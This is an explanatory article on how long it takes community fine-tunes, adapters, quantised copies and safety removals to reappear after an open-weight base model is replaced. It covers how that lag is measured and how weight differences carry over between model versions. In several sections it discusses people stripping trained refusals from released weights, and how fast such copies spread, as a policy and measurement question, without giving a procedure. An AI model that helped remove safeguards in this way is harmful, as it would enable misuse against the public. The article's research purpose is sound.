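# How quickly community modifications carry over when open-weight base models are replaced

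## What do communities build on an open base model, and what happens when it is replaced?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Many people who download one modify it by training it further on their own data, adding small files that alter its behaviour, compressing it to fit on a home computer, or sometimes removing the developer's safeguards against harmful use. Most of these modifications fit only one particular model. When a better model comes out, people who want to use their modifications with it usually have to convert them or make them again. The carry-over lag is the time between the release of the new weights and the reappearance of a modification on them.

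### Weights, and what it means to release them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. Large models have billions of them. The developer sets them by training, in which a program runs the model on large quantities of text or pictures and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The developer can keep the resulting files on its own servers and let people send requests to the model, or it can release the files for download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most downloadable models are open-weight but not open source, because developers withhold the training code and data. Users can therefore modify these models but don't have what they would need to build them themselves.

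Nobody can recall released weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their own copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can keep running the model or post the file elsewhere. The developer also can't make people switch to a corrected version, the way the operator of a closed service can.

Language models usually go through two phases of training. Pre-training produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. The developer then trains it on instructions and good answers, and often on human preferences between answers, to produce the chat version that most people know. Some researchers use "base model" only for the pre-trained version. In the wider sense, a base model is whichever model a modification starts from, which may well be the chat version. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide to describing uploaded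 models, uses the term in this wider sense and gives Zephyr 7B Beta, a chat model, as its example.

### What users make

Derivatives, meaning published models or add-ons made from a base model, mostly appear on model hubs, which are websites for sharing models. The main hubs are Hugging Face and, for image generation, Civitai. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports more than two million models on Hugging Face.

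A fine-tune is a base model trained further on chosen data, such as legal documents or conversations in a minority language. A full fine-tune changes all the weights and is as large as the original. An adapter (usually a LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation") leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a small file of extra weights, which works only with a compatible base. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX image models, gives typical figures in its guide *FLUX.2 Klein Training*. An adapter is 10 to 200 megabytes and takes one to three hours to train on a consumer graphics card, while a full fine-tune takes days to weeks.

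Repackaged copies involve no new training. Somebody converts the weights to another file format or quantises them, which means storing each number less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to publish such copies for people with limited computing power. In a sample of the most downloaded models, Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models rose from about 1 per cent of downloads in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2025.

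Finally, users write software support, the code that lets common programs load, run and train a given model. It is easy to overlook because model hubs don't list it as a derivative. Most people can do little with a new model that has an unfamiliar internal design until someone has written this code.

Quantised copies of a model can outnumber its fine-tunes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) links models on Hugging Face to the models they were derived from. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of those fine-tunes had further derivatives.

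### One adapter, from training to use

An adapter for a drawing style can take little work to make. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes training FLUX.1 [dev], an image model from Black Forest Labs, to draw like the art nouveau poster artist Alphonse Mucha. Using a small set of captioned pictures in his style, Hugging Face froze the model and trained about 4.7 million added parameters, some 0.04 per cent of a total of 11.9 billion. On a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, 700 training steps took 41 minutes and about 9 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face estimated that training the entire model would need around 120 gigabytes.

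A few lines of code then upload the adapter to the hub. Anyone who has FLUX.1 [dev] can download the file, load it on top of the model and ask for a puppy in a pond in the style of Mucha. They can also swap the adapter for another, blend several, or merge one permanently into the base to produce a single full-size model with the style built in. The evidence that the training worked is a handful of sample pictures chosen by Hugging Face, though users would judge a drawing style in roughly the same way. Another user followed the tutorial with the illustrator George Barbier in place of Mucha and published the result as *LoRA for FLUX.1-Dev*. In the data that Laufer and colleagues collected, FLUX.1 [dev] had more direct derivatives than any other model on Hugging Face.

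### What "replaced" means

Black Forest Labs has since released FLUX.2, but FLUX.1 [dev] and the Mucha adapter still work for anyone who has them. Hugging Face lets the owner of an older model add a link to its successor on the older model's page, which stays up. Replacement here means that users, uploads and programming effort move from one model to another, and this can happen slowly or only in part.

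Longpre and colleagues found that a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, came second in downloads among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. It had 2.4 per cent, just behind DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China. An archive copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had another 1.1 per cent. It is hard to say how many of these downloads came from people who still wanted the model, because the researchers also found that automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. They tried to correct for this by counting only downloads from a model's first year on the hub, but a fresh upload of an old model passes that filter.

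### Three ways onto a new base

Sometimes a modification works on the new model unchanged. FLUX.2 [klein], the small version of FLUX.2, comes in a standard form that needs 50 steps to make a picture and a faster form that needs four. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, reports that an adapter trained on the standard form also loads on the fast one and usually gives even better results there. Batifol works for Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.2, and the two forms come from the same release, so this is close to the most favourable case possible. Compatibility is generally much narrower. Civitai's *Flux 2 Klein LoRA training* offers separate training for the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter sizes of the same model and pairs each adapter with the size it was trained on. For the same reason, *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes,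 says it is critical for anyone publishing an adapter to state the exact base model and revision.

Another option is conversion, which uses the old modification's weights to compute a version that fits the new base, without using the original training data. Whether this works depends on how similar the two base models are internally.

The third way is to train the modification again on the new base model, with the same or similar data and much the same recipe. NOEMA, a commercial image-generation studio, did this for FLUX.2 [klein] with squireflux, an illustration adapter first made for FLUX.1 [dev]. It published the retrained version, *squireflux-klein*, with the 18 captioned pictures and the settings, so anyone can repeat the training. NOEMA also calls the adapter a "conversion", so the labels on a hub don't always distinguish conversion from retraining.

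A style adapter can be remade for a new base model even if its original training pictures are lost, because the old model is still available to generate new ones. For Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] Training Example*, the company generated 27 pictures with FLUX.1 [dev] and various style adapters, then trained a FLUX.2 adapter on them. The captions described what each picture showed but not its style, so that the new adapter would associate the style with a made-up trigger word.

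The same is true of text models. *Narrowing the Gap* (2025) trained three open language models for use in teaching, of different sizes and from two developers, on the same dataset with the same settings. The purpose was to compare the models, and none was replacing another, but the experiment shows that once the data exist, adapting another base model can take little more than another training run.

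Training a small adapter takes little time or money. Batifol puts it at about an hour and 50 cents of rented computing for the smaller FLUX.2 [klein], and Civitai says a typical run on its own service finishes in under ten minutes. Training time alone would delay adapters for a new model by no more than a day, but somebody must also want the modification on the new base, still have the data or be able to recreate them, and have software that can handle the model. The Mucha adapter, for example, loads through FluxPipeline, a component of Hugging Face's Diffusers library. NOEMA's instructions for the newer adapter use a different component, Flux2Pipeline, which programmers had to write first.

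### Safeguards, and why the speed matters

Closed services can combine several safeguards, which are developers' measures against harmful use. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely and adds layers that check inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Those layers are separate programs on the company's servers, and a file of weights does not contain them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied the company's open-weight language models, therefore tells developers that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its hosted products. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says users can trivially disable it. The institute sees some value in such filters against accidents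 and unsophisticated misuse.

When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, that behaviour becomes part of the weights, so it is included in the download. But anyone who has the weights can change them again. Safety removal is a deliberate change that makes the model stop refusing. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can do this quickly and cheaply.

Developers can also filter the training data, removing material on dangerous subjects before training so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a widely accepted way to make models safer, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the protection lasts because a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. Someone who removes the refusals from such a model gets a model that will answer dangerous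 requests but lacks the filtered knowledge, though a user can still supply that information when using the model. The *Framework* cites studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues warn that filtering may harm beneficial capabilities. Both could be right if the loss falls on legitimate work closely related to the dangerous subject.

The carry-over lag limits how long trained refusals on a new release can hold back people who cannot remove them, because the protection ends once somebody else publishes a version without refusals that those people can run. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves. A published copy removes the need for skill, but if it is too large for ordinary hardware, or no common program can load it, it helps few people until repackaged copies and software support become available.

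People who already have a copy of the old model with its refusals removed lose nothing when the new one appears. The new model's refusals deny them only the capabilities the old one lacks, and only until those refusals are removed too. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who has withdrawn a harmful open-weight model can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. That depends on users switching, which they have less reason to do while the adapters and fine-tunes they rely on exist only for the old model. The plan would work better if ordinary modifications carried over quickly, but quick removal of the replacement's safeguards would undo much of it.

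## How is the lag measured?

To measure a carry-over lag, a researcher has to decide when it starts and ends. It can start when the developer announces the new model, or only when people can download the weights. It can end when the first modified version appears, or much later, when most people have moved to the new model. Depending on these choices, the measured lag for the same replacement can be two days or three weeks.

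### When the clock stops

The simplest measure is the time from a new model's release to its first derivative, which shows how soon at least one person was able and willing to modify it. This is often the most useful measure for safety removal, since one published copy can be enough. But it depends on a single upload, which may be broken, mislabelled or the developer's own. If the developer publishes quantised copies on release day, as Hugging Face recommends, the lag for repackaged copies is zero even though no user has made one.

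The time to the tenth derivative better indicates whether modifying the model has become routine, and one odd upload can't change it much. This measure works best if researchers count publishers rather than files, since one person can upload ten quantised versions of the same model in an afternoon.

Ten uploads may all be poor, so measuring the time to a derivative that works well requires a test and a pass mark. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) provides a precedent. It takes base models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, picks out the fine-tunes that raised average benchmark scores, and plots them by days since the base model's release. Testing a safety removal would require two tests, one for whether the model still refuses and one for whether it is as capable as before.

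A researcher can also measure the lag as the time until the new base receives more new derivatives each week than the old one. This crossover shows when the community moved, but it may never come if users scatter among several successors. Its date also depends on what counts as one base. Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of the same model as separate bases. If a new model comes in four sizes and its predecessor came in one, the predecessor could stay ahead of each size long after the four together had overtaken it.

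These measures only approximate the carry-over lag, because the first derivative of a new model may be something that never existed for the old one. A strict measurement would start from a list of modifications made for the old model and record when each reappears, if it ever does. The squireflux adapter that NOEMA retrained for FLUX.2 [klein] would be one entry. Most of the available evidence consists of upload counts, which are far easier to collect.

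Another approach is to fit a curve to the whole build-up of derivatives. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrow one from research on how scientific papers collect citations. If c(t) is the number of fine-tunes t months after release, then

c(t) = exp[λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter λ sets the eventual total, which is exp(λ) − 1, while μ sets how soon the fine-tunes arrive and σ how widely they spread over time. Solving for t gives the date of the nth fine-tune:

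t = exp[μ + σ Φ⁻¹(ln(1 + n)/λ)]

With invented values of λ = 5, μ = ln 3 and σ = 1, a model ends up with 147 fine-tunes, getting its first after about one month and its tenth after just under three. One fitted curve can therefore, in principle, give several of the measures at once, but Bhandari and colleagues count by the month, which is too coarse for anything that happens within days. Some of their fits also fail badly, with λ values of 100,000 or more, which would mean more fine-tunes than there are atoms in the universe. They attribute these failures to models whose popularity jumped too suddenly for the curve to fit.

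### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer announces model A on 1 March, opens it as a hosted service on 8 March and releases the weights on 22 March, and somebody publishes the first fine-tune on 24 March. The lag is 23 days from the announcement, 16 from the hosted service and two from the weights. The developer of model B does all three on the same day, and the first fine-tune follows five days later. People were much quicker with B if the lag is counted from the announcement, but quicker with A if it is counted from the release of the weights.

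The natural start for a carry-over lag is the release of the weights, since outsiders can't modify them before then. The dates when the model was announced and first offered as a hosted service are also worth recording. People can collect data and make plans once a model is announced, so a long wait before release may shorten the lag even if no one works faster. And a developer who runs a model behind its own filters for two weeks before releasing the weights has had two weeks of protection, however quickly users remove the refusals afterwards.

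The date on which the weights became available can be hard to determine. Hugging Face's creation date shows when somebody created the repository, meaning the model's page and files. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* has developers prepare the repository first and make it public when they are ready. If a developer created the base model's repository a week before release, a fine-tune published on release day appears to have taken a week. If a user creates a repository for a fine-tune and finishes the work later, the lag appears shorter than it was.

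The creation date is useless for models uploaded before 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began recording it. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face gave every existing model that date, so a model from 2019 and its fine-tune from 2021 show a lag of zero. Bhandari and colleagues left out GPT-2 and the BERT models for this reason, although they describe 2 March 2022 as the models' upload date.

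Mixing dates from different platforms adds further error, because many developers keep their code on GitHub and their weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models. Either site could come first, and changes on GitHub took 15.82 days on average to show up on Hugging Face. One Indonesian language model had a GitHub repository 22 months before its Hugging Face one. The study matched activity by time and did not trace individual files, so these figures are only a rough guide to when weights moved. Still, using GitHub dates for some models and Hugging Face dates for others could easily introduce errors larger than the lags being measured.

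### Releases that nobody has modified yet

When a researcher stops collecting data, some models will still have no derivatives. Their lag is unknown, but it is at least as long as the time the researcher watched them. Statisticians call such cases censored and handle them with survival analysis, a set of methods also used when a medical trial ends and some patients are still alive.

Dropping the censored cases removes mainly slow ones and makes the lag look too short. The usual alternative is the estimator that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in *Nonparametric estimation from incomplete observations* (1958). It estimates S(t), the chance that a release is still unmodified after day t. If n releases were still unmodified and under observation at the start of a day, and d of them were modified that day, the share that got through the day unmodified is 1 − d/n. S(t) is the product of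 these shares over all days up to t on which somebody modified a release.

In a hypothetical set of eight releases, users modify five after 1, 1, 2, 4 and 9 days. The other three are still unmodified when observation ends, at 5, 10 and 30 days.

| Day | Still unmodified and observed | Modified that day | Share that got through | Estimate S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
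| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.333 |

The estimate doesn't change on day 5, when one release drops out of observation. That release counts as unmodified until then and leaves the calculation afterwards, so only three remain on day 9. The median lag is the first day on which the estimate reaches one half, here four days. If the researcher excludes the three unmodified releases, the median of the other five is two days.

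The method can't show what happens after day 30, and because a third of the releases are still unmodified by then, it can't give an average lag either. With only eight releases, the estimates are also imprecise. The standard error on day 4 is about 0.18, so the true share still unmodified could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent.

A less obvious weakness is the assumption that releases which drop out of observation early would have behaved like the others. This fails if, for example, a developer withdraws a model because people have started sharing a modified version. The release is then recorded as unmodified when observation ended, even though users had modified it quickly.

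### Errors in hub records

The calculation also assumes that the hub's records are right. On Hugging Face, uploaders fill in the name of the parent model themselves, and many leave it blank. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30 per cent of models name a parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share of derivatives with a missing label is lower than the share of all models without one. If the first derivative of a new model has no label, the researcher finds a later one instead and overestimates the lag. If none of a release's derivatives are labelled, it appears to have no derivatives at all.

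Wrong labels can make the new model's measured lag too short, when a fine-tune of the old model names the new one as its parent, or too long, when a fine-tune of the new model names the old one. Merged models combine the weights of several parents, but Longpre and colleagues credit only the first parent listed when they trace downloads back to base models. A lag study that followed this rule would miss every merge that lists the new base second.

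Uploaders also often leave out how they made a model. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that 52.7 per cent of 317,133 language models had no label for this. They trained classifiers to predict the missing labels from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning alone became the most common pattern. Anyone who counts only labelled fine-tunes will therefore miss many and overstate the lag, though some of the predicted labels will be wrong.

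Researchers can check a model's parentage from its weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model of about 15 gigabytes. In the main test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. But it can produce a tie when two possible parents are closely related, as with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B. This is a problem for studying replacement, because the old and new models are often closely related. The tool also misclassified one very light fine-tune as a quantised copy.

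Safety removal is harder to track because no standard label marks it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms and reviewed everything that 15 known publishers had uploaded. Of the 17,727 candidates, 30.3 per cent were irrelevant. A keyword search misses models with innocuous names, which makes the measured lag too long, while any irrelevant models left in the sample make it too short.

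10a Labs used a language model, GPT-5, to classify the candidates in a single pass, and nobody compared its answers with human judgements. False positives distort the time to the first derivative more than misses do. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless uploads and 100 of them appear on release day, there is an 87 per cent chance that it flags at least one, producing a false "first safety removal" with a lag of zero. A miss matters only if it is the true first derivative, and even then another may follow soon after. The time to the tenth derivative is affected much less, because those 100 uploads would produce only two false positives on average.

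Human labelling helps but may not be enough. Longpre and colleagues trained paid annotators and had an expert review about a tenth of their labels, which were at least 90 per cent accurate in every category. That is accurate enough to track broad trends in downloads, but somebody would still have to check the earliest uploads individually to establish which came first.

Deleted repositories make the measured lag too long, because the earliest versions may be gone by the time anyone looks. Longpre and colleagues' download history leaves out models that their owners or the hub had removed or made private. 10a Labs had already collected its data when an account with 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face, and a later search would have found none of them. Deletion probably affects modifications that remove safeguards more than ordinary fine-tunes, since a hub has more reason to take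 the former down.

Counting copies as new work understates the time to the tenth derivative. 10a Labs separated original safety removals from repackaged copies and found about 2.4 copies for each original. At that rate, ten uploads would contain about three originals. The date of the first quantised copy is still worth recording separately, since many users have to wait for it.

Some people never publish their modifications, or share them only with friends. Others use platforms that a given study doesn't cover. 10a Labs, for example, did not search private repositories or the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. A public upload therefore shows only that somebody had made the modification by that date, and the true lag may be shorter.

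Most of these errors make the lag look too long, but studying only popular models makes it look too short for the typical release, because popular models attract more people who might modify them. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tunes. Longpre and colleagues leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads and draw their detailed sample from the 200 most downloaded in each week. This bias may not matter to someone concerned mainly with the most widely used models.

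### More people, shorter lags

The time to the first derivative is the time taken by the fastest attempt, so it tends to fall as more people try, even if nobody works any faster. Suppose each person who sets out to modify a new model has a 5 per cent chance of finishing within a day. With 20 people working independently, the chance that at least one finishes on the first day is 64 per cent, and with 100 it is over 99 per cent.

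If the time each person needs follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing is the same every day, the expected wait for the first finisher is the individual average divided by the number of people. With an individual average of 30 days, ten people produce a first derivative in three days on average, and 100 people in about seven hours. A lag that shrinks from year to year may therefore reflect better tools or only more people. The time to the tenth derivative has the same problem. The crossover date is a safer measure because equal growth in the number of people working on each base leaves the comparison unchanged.

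The calculation assumes that people work independently, but often they don't. If everyone is waiting for the same software to support the new model, the lag can't be shorter than that wait, however many volunteers there are.

One remedy is to adjust for the number of people trying. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* does something similar for quality, scaling improvements in benchmark scores by the logarithm of the number of derivatives. A logarithm is reasonable for the best score among many, which tends to rise slowly as attempts are added, but waiting times fall much faster. Under the exponential assumption, the lag should be multiplied by the number of people, which gives 30 person-days for both crowds in the example. This adjustment is difficult in practice because hubs record only the people who publish something, not those who try and give up.

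### The missing study

No study appears to have reported how long the first safety removal took to appear across a large set of releases, including releases where none appeared. For ordinary derivatives, much of the data needed to measure the lag is already public. Laufer and colleagues have released the parent links and creation dates of 1.86 million models, and Longpre and colleagues have released weekly download histories from June 2020 to August 2025. Since 28 May 2026, Hugging Face (2026) has let visitors hide all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies and see only base models. This makes it easier to list releases nobody has modified, although an unlabelled fine-tune would presumably appear as a base model.

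With these data, one could already calculate the number of days from each base model's release to its first labelled fine-tune, adapter and quantised copy, for models released since March 2022, and treat those without derivatives as censored. The result would include all the labelling errors and miss deleted models. It also couldn't distinguish modifications that remove safeguards, because Hugging Face files them under the same headings as other derivatives.

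A proper study would have to follow new releases as they happen. It would choose them by a rule fixed in advance, such as every base model from a given list of developers over two years, so that it includes the failures. For each release, it would record when the developer announced the model, opened the hosted service and released the weights, and when common software could load the model. It would also save daily copies of the listings on several hubs to record models that later disappear.

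For each derivative, the researchers would need to record its publisher, release date and type, and whether a version existed for the previous model. They would use the weights to check which model it was derived from, and test whether it works. A person should confirm the earliest few derivatives for every release, since the time to the first derivative depends entirely on them. The number of active publishers and the downloads in the first week would roughly indicate the size of the community. For releases that drop out, the researchers would note the date and the reason. They could publish the dates and counts of safety removals without naming the models or saying where to find them.

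With a hundred releases instead of eight, and few dropping out early, the standard error at the median would fall from 0.18 to about 0.05.

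## Which modifications can be moved to a new base, and which must be made again?

If a modification's old weights work on the new base, it can reappear within minutes of the release. Otherwise, somebody has to make it again. Whether the old weights work depends mostly on how similar the two base models are internally.

### What an old modification does to a new model

A fine-tune normally has the same number of weights as its base, in the same places, so anyone with both files can subtract one from the other:

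Δ = fine-tuned weights − base weights

Adding Δ to the base reproduces the fine-tune. An adapter is a compressed Δ. Models store their weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. For a matrix W, a LoRA adapter supplies two much thinner matrices, B and A, and the software uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs only 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many.

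A tiny model with two inputs and two internal units can show what happens when somebody adds an old Δ to a new base. Each row of its 2-by-2 weight matrix holds one unit's weights, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. Fine-tuning raises the first unit's first weight from 2 to 3, so Δ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The table gives the output when both inputs are 1.

| Model | First unit's weights | Second unit's weights | Output |
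|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Old base + Δ (the fine-tune) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Updated base | (2.2, 0) | (0, 1.1) | 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1 |
| Updated base + Δ | (3.2, 0) | (0, 1.1) | 3.2 − 1.1 = 2.1 |
| Rearranged base | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Rearranged base + Δ | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Rearranged base + Δ with its rows swapped | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 − 1 = 2 |

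The updated base has slightly different weights from the old one, and Δ still raises its output by 1. The rearranged base computes exactly what the old base did, but its two units have changed places, so its output is the second unit minus the first. Adding the same Δ lowers the output by 1. Real models can differ in this way because training does not determine which unit computes what, and two runs from different random starts will generally arrange their units differently.

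If the shapes differ, the addition is impossible. For example, a 2-by-2 Δ cannot be added to the 2-by-3 matrix of a base with three inputs.

An adapter can also fail when the part of the model it modifies has barely changed. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adapter's effect depends on the values it receives from the base model's earlier layers. The Δ in the example responds only to the first input. If further training moved the information carried by that input to the second, Δ would amplify the wrong thing.

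### Old tuning on a new Llama

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of adding an old Δ to a new language model. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, each released as a pre-trained model and as an "Instruct" version tuned to follow instructions. They subtracted pre-trained Llama 3.0 from Llama 3.0 Instruct and added the difference to pre-trained Llama 3.1, without any training.

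| Test | Llama 3.1, pre-trained | Llama 3.1 + Δ from 3.0 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.0 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| ARC-C (reasoning) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |

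The transferred update beat Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on GPQA and IFEval and came within a point of it on ARC-C. It fell about 7 points short on GSM8K, 20 on MATH and 8 on MMLU, where it also scored slightly below the pre-trained model.

On five of the six tests, though, the result is within 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct. The old tuning seems to have carried over almost intact, without the improvements Meta made to its tuning between the two versions. That counts as success for somebody who only wants their own fine-tune on the new base, but they gain little by moving, except on IFEval. The two pre-trained models score within two points of each other on every test, so this was an easy replacement.

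Lin and colleagues also tested transfer from the newer model to the older one. With the Δ from Llama 3.1 added, Llama 3.0 scored 44.7 on MATH, far above the 28.8 of its own Instruct version, but only 25.9 on GPQA, where the Instruct version scored 31.5. With the Δ from Tülu 3.1, another fine-tune of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.0 scored 85.8 on GSM8K and 82.6 on IFEval, close to Tülu 3.1's own 89.9 and 84.1.

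Their language experiment is closer to what community fine-tuners do. They trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on 14,500 to 16,700 examples in each of three languages, then added each Δ to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The Malagasy score rose modestly, from 27.6 to 32.3. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0 to 32.3. Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, so the old modification didn't help. The experiment didn't include a Llama 3.1 trained on the same language data, so it can't show how much better retraining would have been.

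Lin and colleagues tested when transfer fails by treating snapshots from the training of a single model, OLMo 2 7B, as successive versions. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same maths problems, then added the resulting weight changes (Δ) to other snapshots. The last snapshot scored 65.5 on GSM8K untuned and 75.5 with its own fine-tuning. It scored 77.1 with the Δ from the snapshot just before it, but 19.6 with the Δ from the earliest snapshot, which destroyed most of the ability it already had.

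These snapshots all have the same design and come from the same run, but they fell into two groups, one from the main phase of pre-training and one from a later phase on higher-quality and specialised data. Updates transferred best within a group, so matching weight shapes are not enough. Lin and colleagues connect this to linear mode connectivity, which two models have when every point on the straight line between their weights also gives a model that works well. They also suggest that the new base must already be fairly capable. Within the earlier group, transferred updates helped but stayed more than 20 points behind fine-tuning the snapshot directly.

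### Matching the internal units

In the tiny model, swapping the rows of Δ made it work again. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) does this for full-size transformers, the design behind most language models and many image models. The method uses no training data. It compares the weights of the old and new bases to work out which units correspond, then reorders Δ to match before adding it to the new base.

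Transformers make the matching harder because they group many of their units into attention heads, and a reordering that mixes units from different heads changes what the model computes. Rinaldi and colleagues therefore match whole heads first, by comparing the singular values of each head's weights, which stay the same however the head's units are ordered. They then match the units within each pair of heads. The method also has to keep the order of units consistent where the model adds a layer's input to its output. Once somebody has matched two bases, they can move any number of fine-tunes between them.

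The researchers tested this on two versions of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. The versions had the same design but different training data. Adding the old Δ unchanged made the new version worse on all four tasks. For instance, its accuracy at reading house numbers fell from 46 to 24 per cent. Adding the reordered Δ instead raised it to just under 50 per cent. On satellite images, the new version scored 49 per cent alone, 41 with the unchanged Δ and 54 with the reordered one. General ability, measured on a separate set of pictures, dropped by less than half a point.

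The fine-tunes had scored well above 95 per cent on both tasks on the old base, so reordering recovered only about a tenth of the lost skill. Adjusting how strongly the difference applied in each layer, using ten labelled pictures per category, brought the scores to about 59 per cent on satellite images and 56 per cent on house numbers. Rinaldi and colleagues say that the original fine-tune must be good for the transfer to help, and that a better way of matching units might recover more. Reordering can't supply a layer that the new model lacks, so the method works only between models with the same design.

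Dinh and colleagues correct for changed inputs instead. They ran the same text through Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also handles images. They used regression to find the matrix T that best converts the new model's internal values into the old one's. Replacing A with AT⊤ gives an old adapter roughly the values it was trained on. They offer this only as a starting point for more training, and on most of the tasks they tried, it did better than starting with a blank adapter.

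### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL and Flux

The differences between bases are larger for image adapters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Flux all turn noise into a picture step by step, working on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. *X-Adapter* (Ran, Cun and colleagues, 2023) explains why add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5 don't fit SDXL. The layers the add-ons attach to may have different dimensions in SDXL or be missing. The two models also compress pictures differently, so the same latent values stand for different pictures.

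Flux's architecture differs even more. Both Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that repeatedly shrinks its input and then enlarges it again. *AnyStyle* (2026) describes Flux as a diffusion transformer that takes its prompts through two text encoders, CLIP and T5. A Stable Diffusion adapter changes U-Net layers, which Flux does not have.

X-Adapter gets around the mismatch by running the old and new models together. The old adapter stays in an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and extra layers translate that model's internal signals into guidance for SDXL. Ran and colleagues trained these layers once, on 300,000 images with four data-centre graphics cards, and could then use old adapters without retraining them. Five people rated pictures made with style adapters built for the old model on a scale from 1 to 5. X-Adapter scored 4.38 for quality, against 2.93 for Stable Diffusion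 1.5 alone. It scored 4.14 for faithfulness to the style, against 3.45 when SDXL only reworked a picture from the old model.

Ran and colleagues found that X-Adapter is weaker at preserving identity, for example when an add-on makes the model draw a specific person. Users also have to run two models for every picture, and they don't get an SDXL adapter they can share.

*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) produces a file for the new model, but only if the original adapter has a special form. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength. A LoRA-X adapter changes only the strengths of the base's strongest directions. To move the adapter, the method re-expresses those changes in the new base's directions, using only layers where the two models are similar. This requires no training or pictures.

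In a test between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a slimmed-down version of the same model, the moved adapter scored 0.307 on an automatic measure of picture quality and fit to the prompt, slightly above the 0.296 of one trained directly on the slimmed-down model. An ordinary LoRA adapter moved the same way scored 0.247, compared with 0.315 for one trained directly. This seriously limits the method's use for communities with large collections of ordinary adapters.

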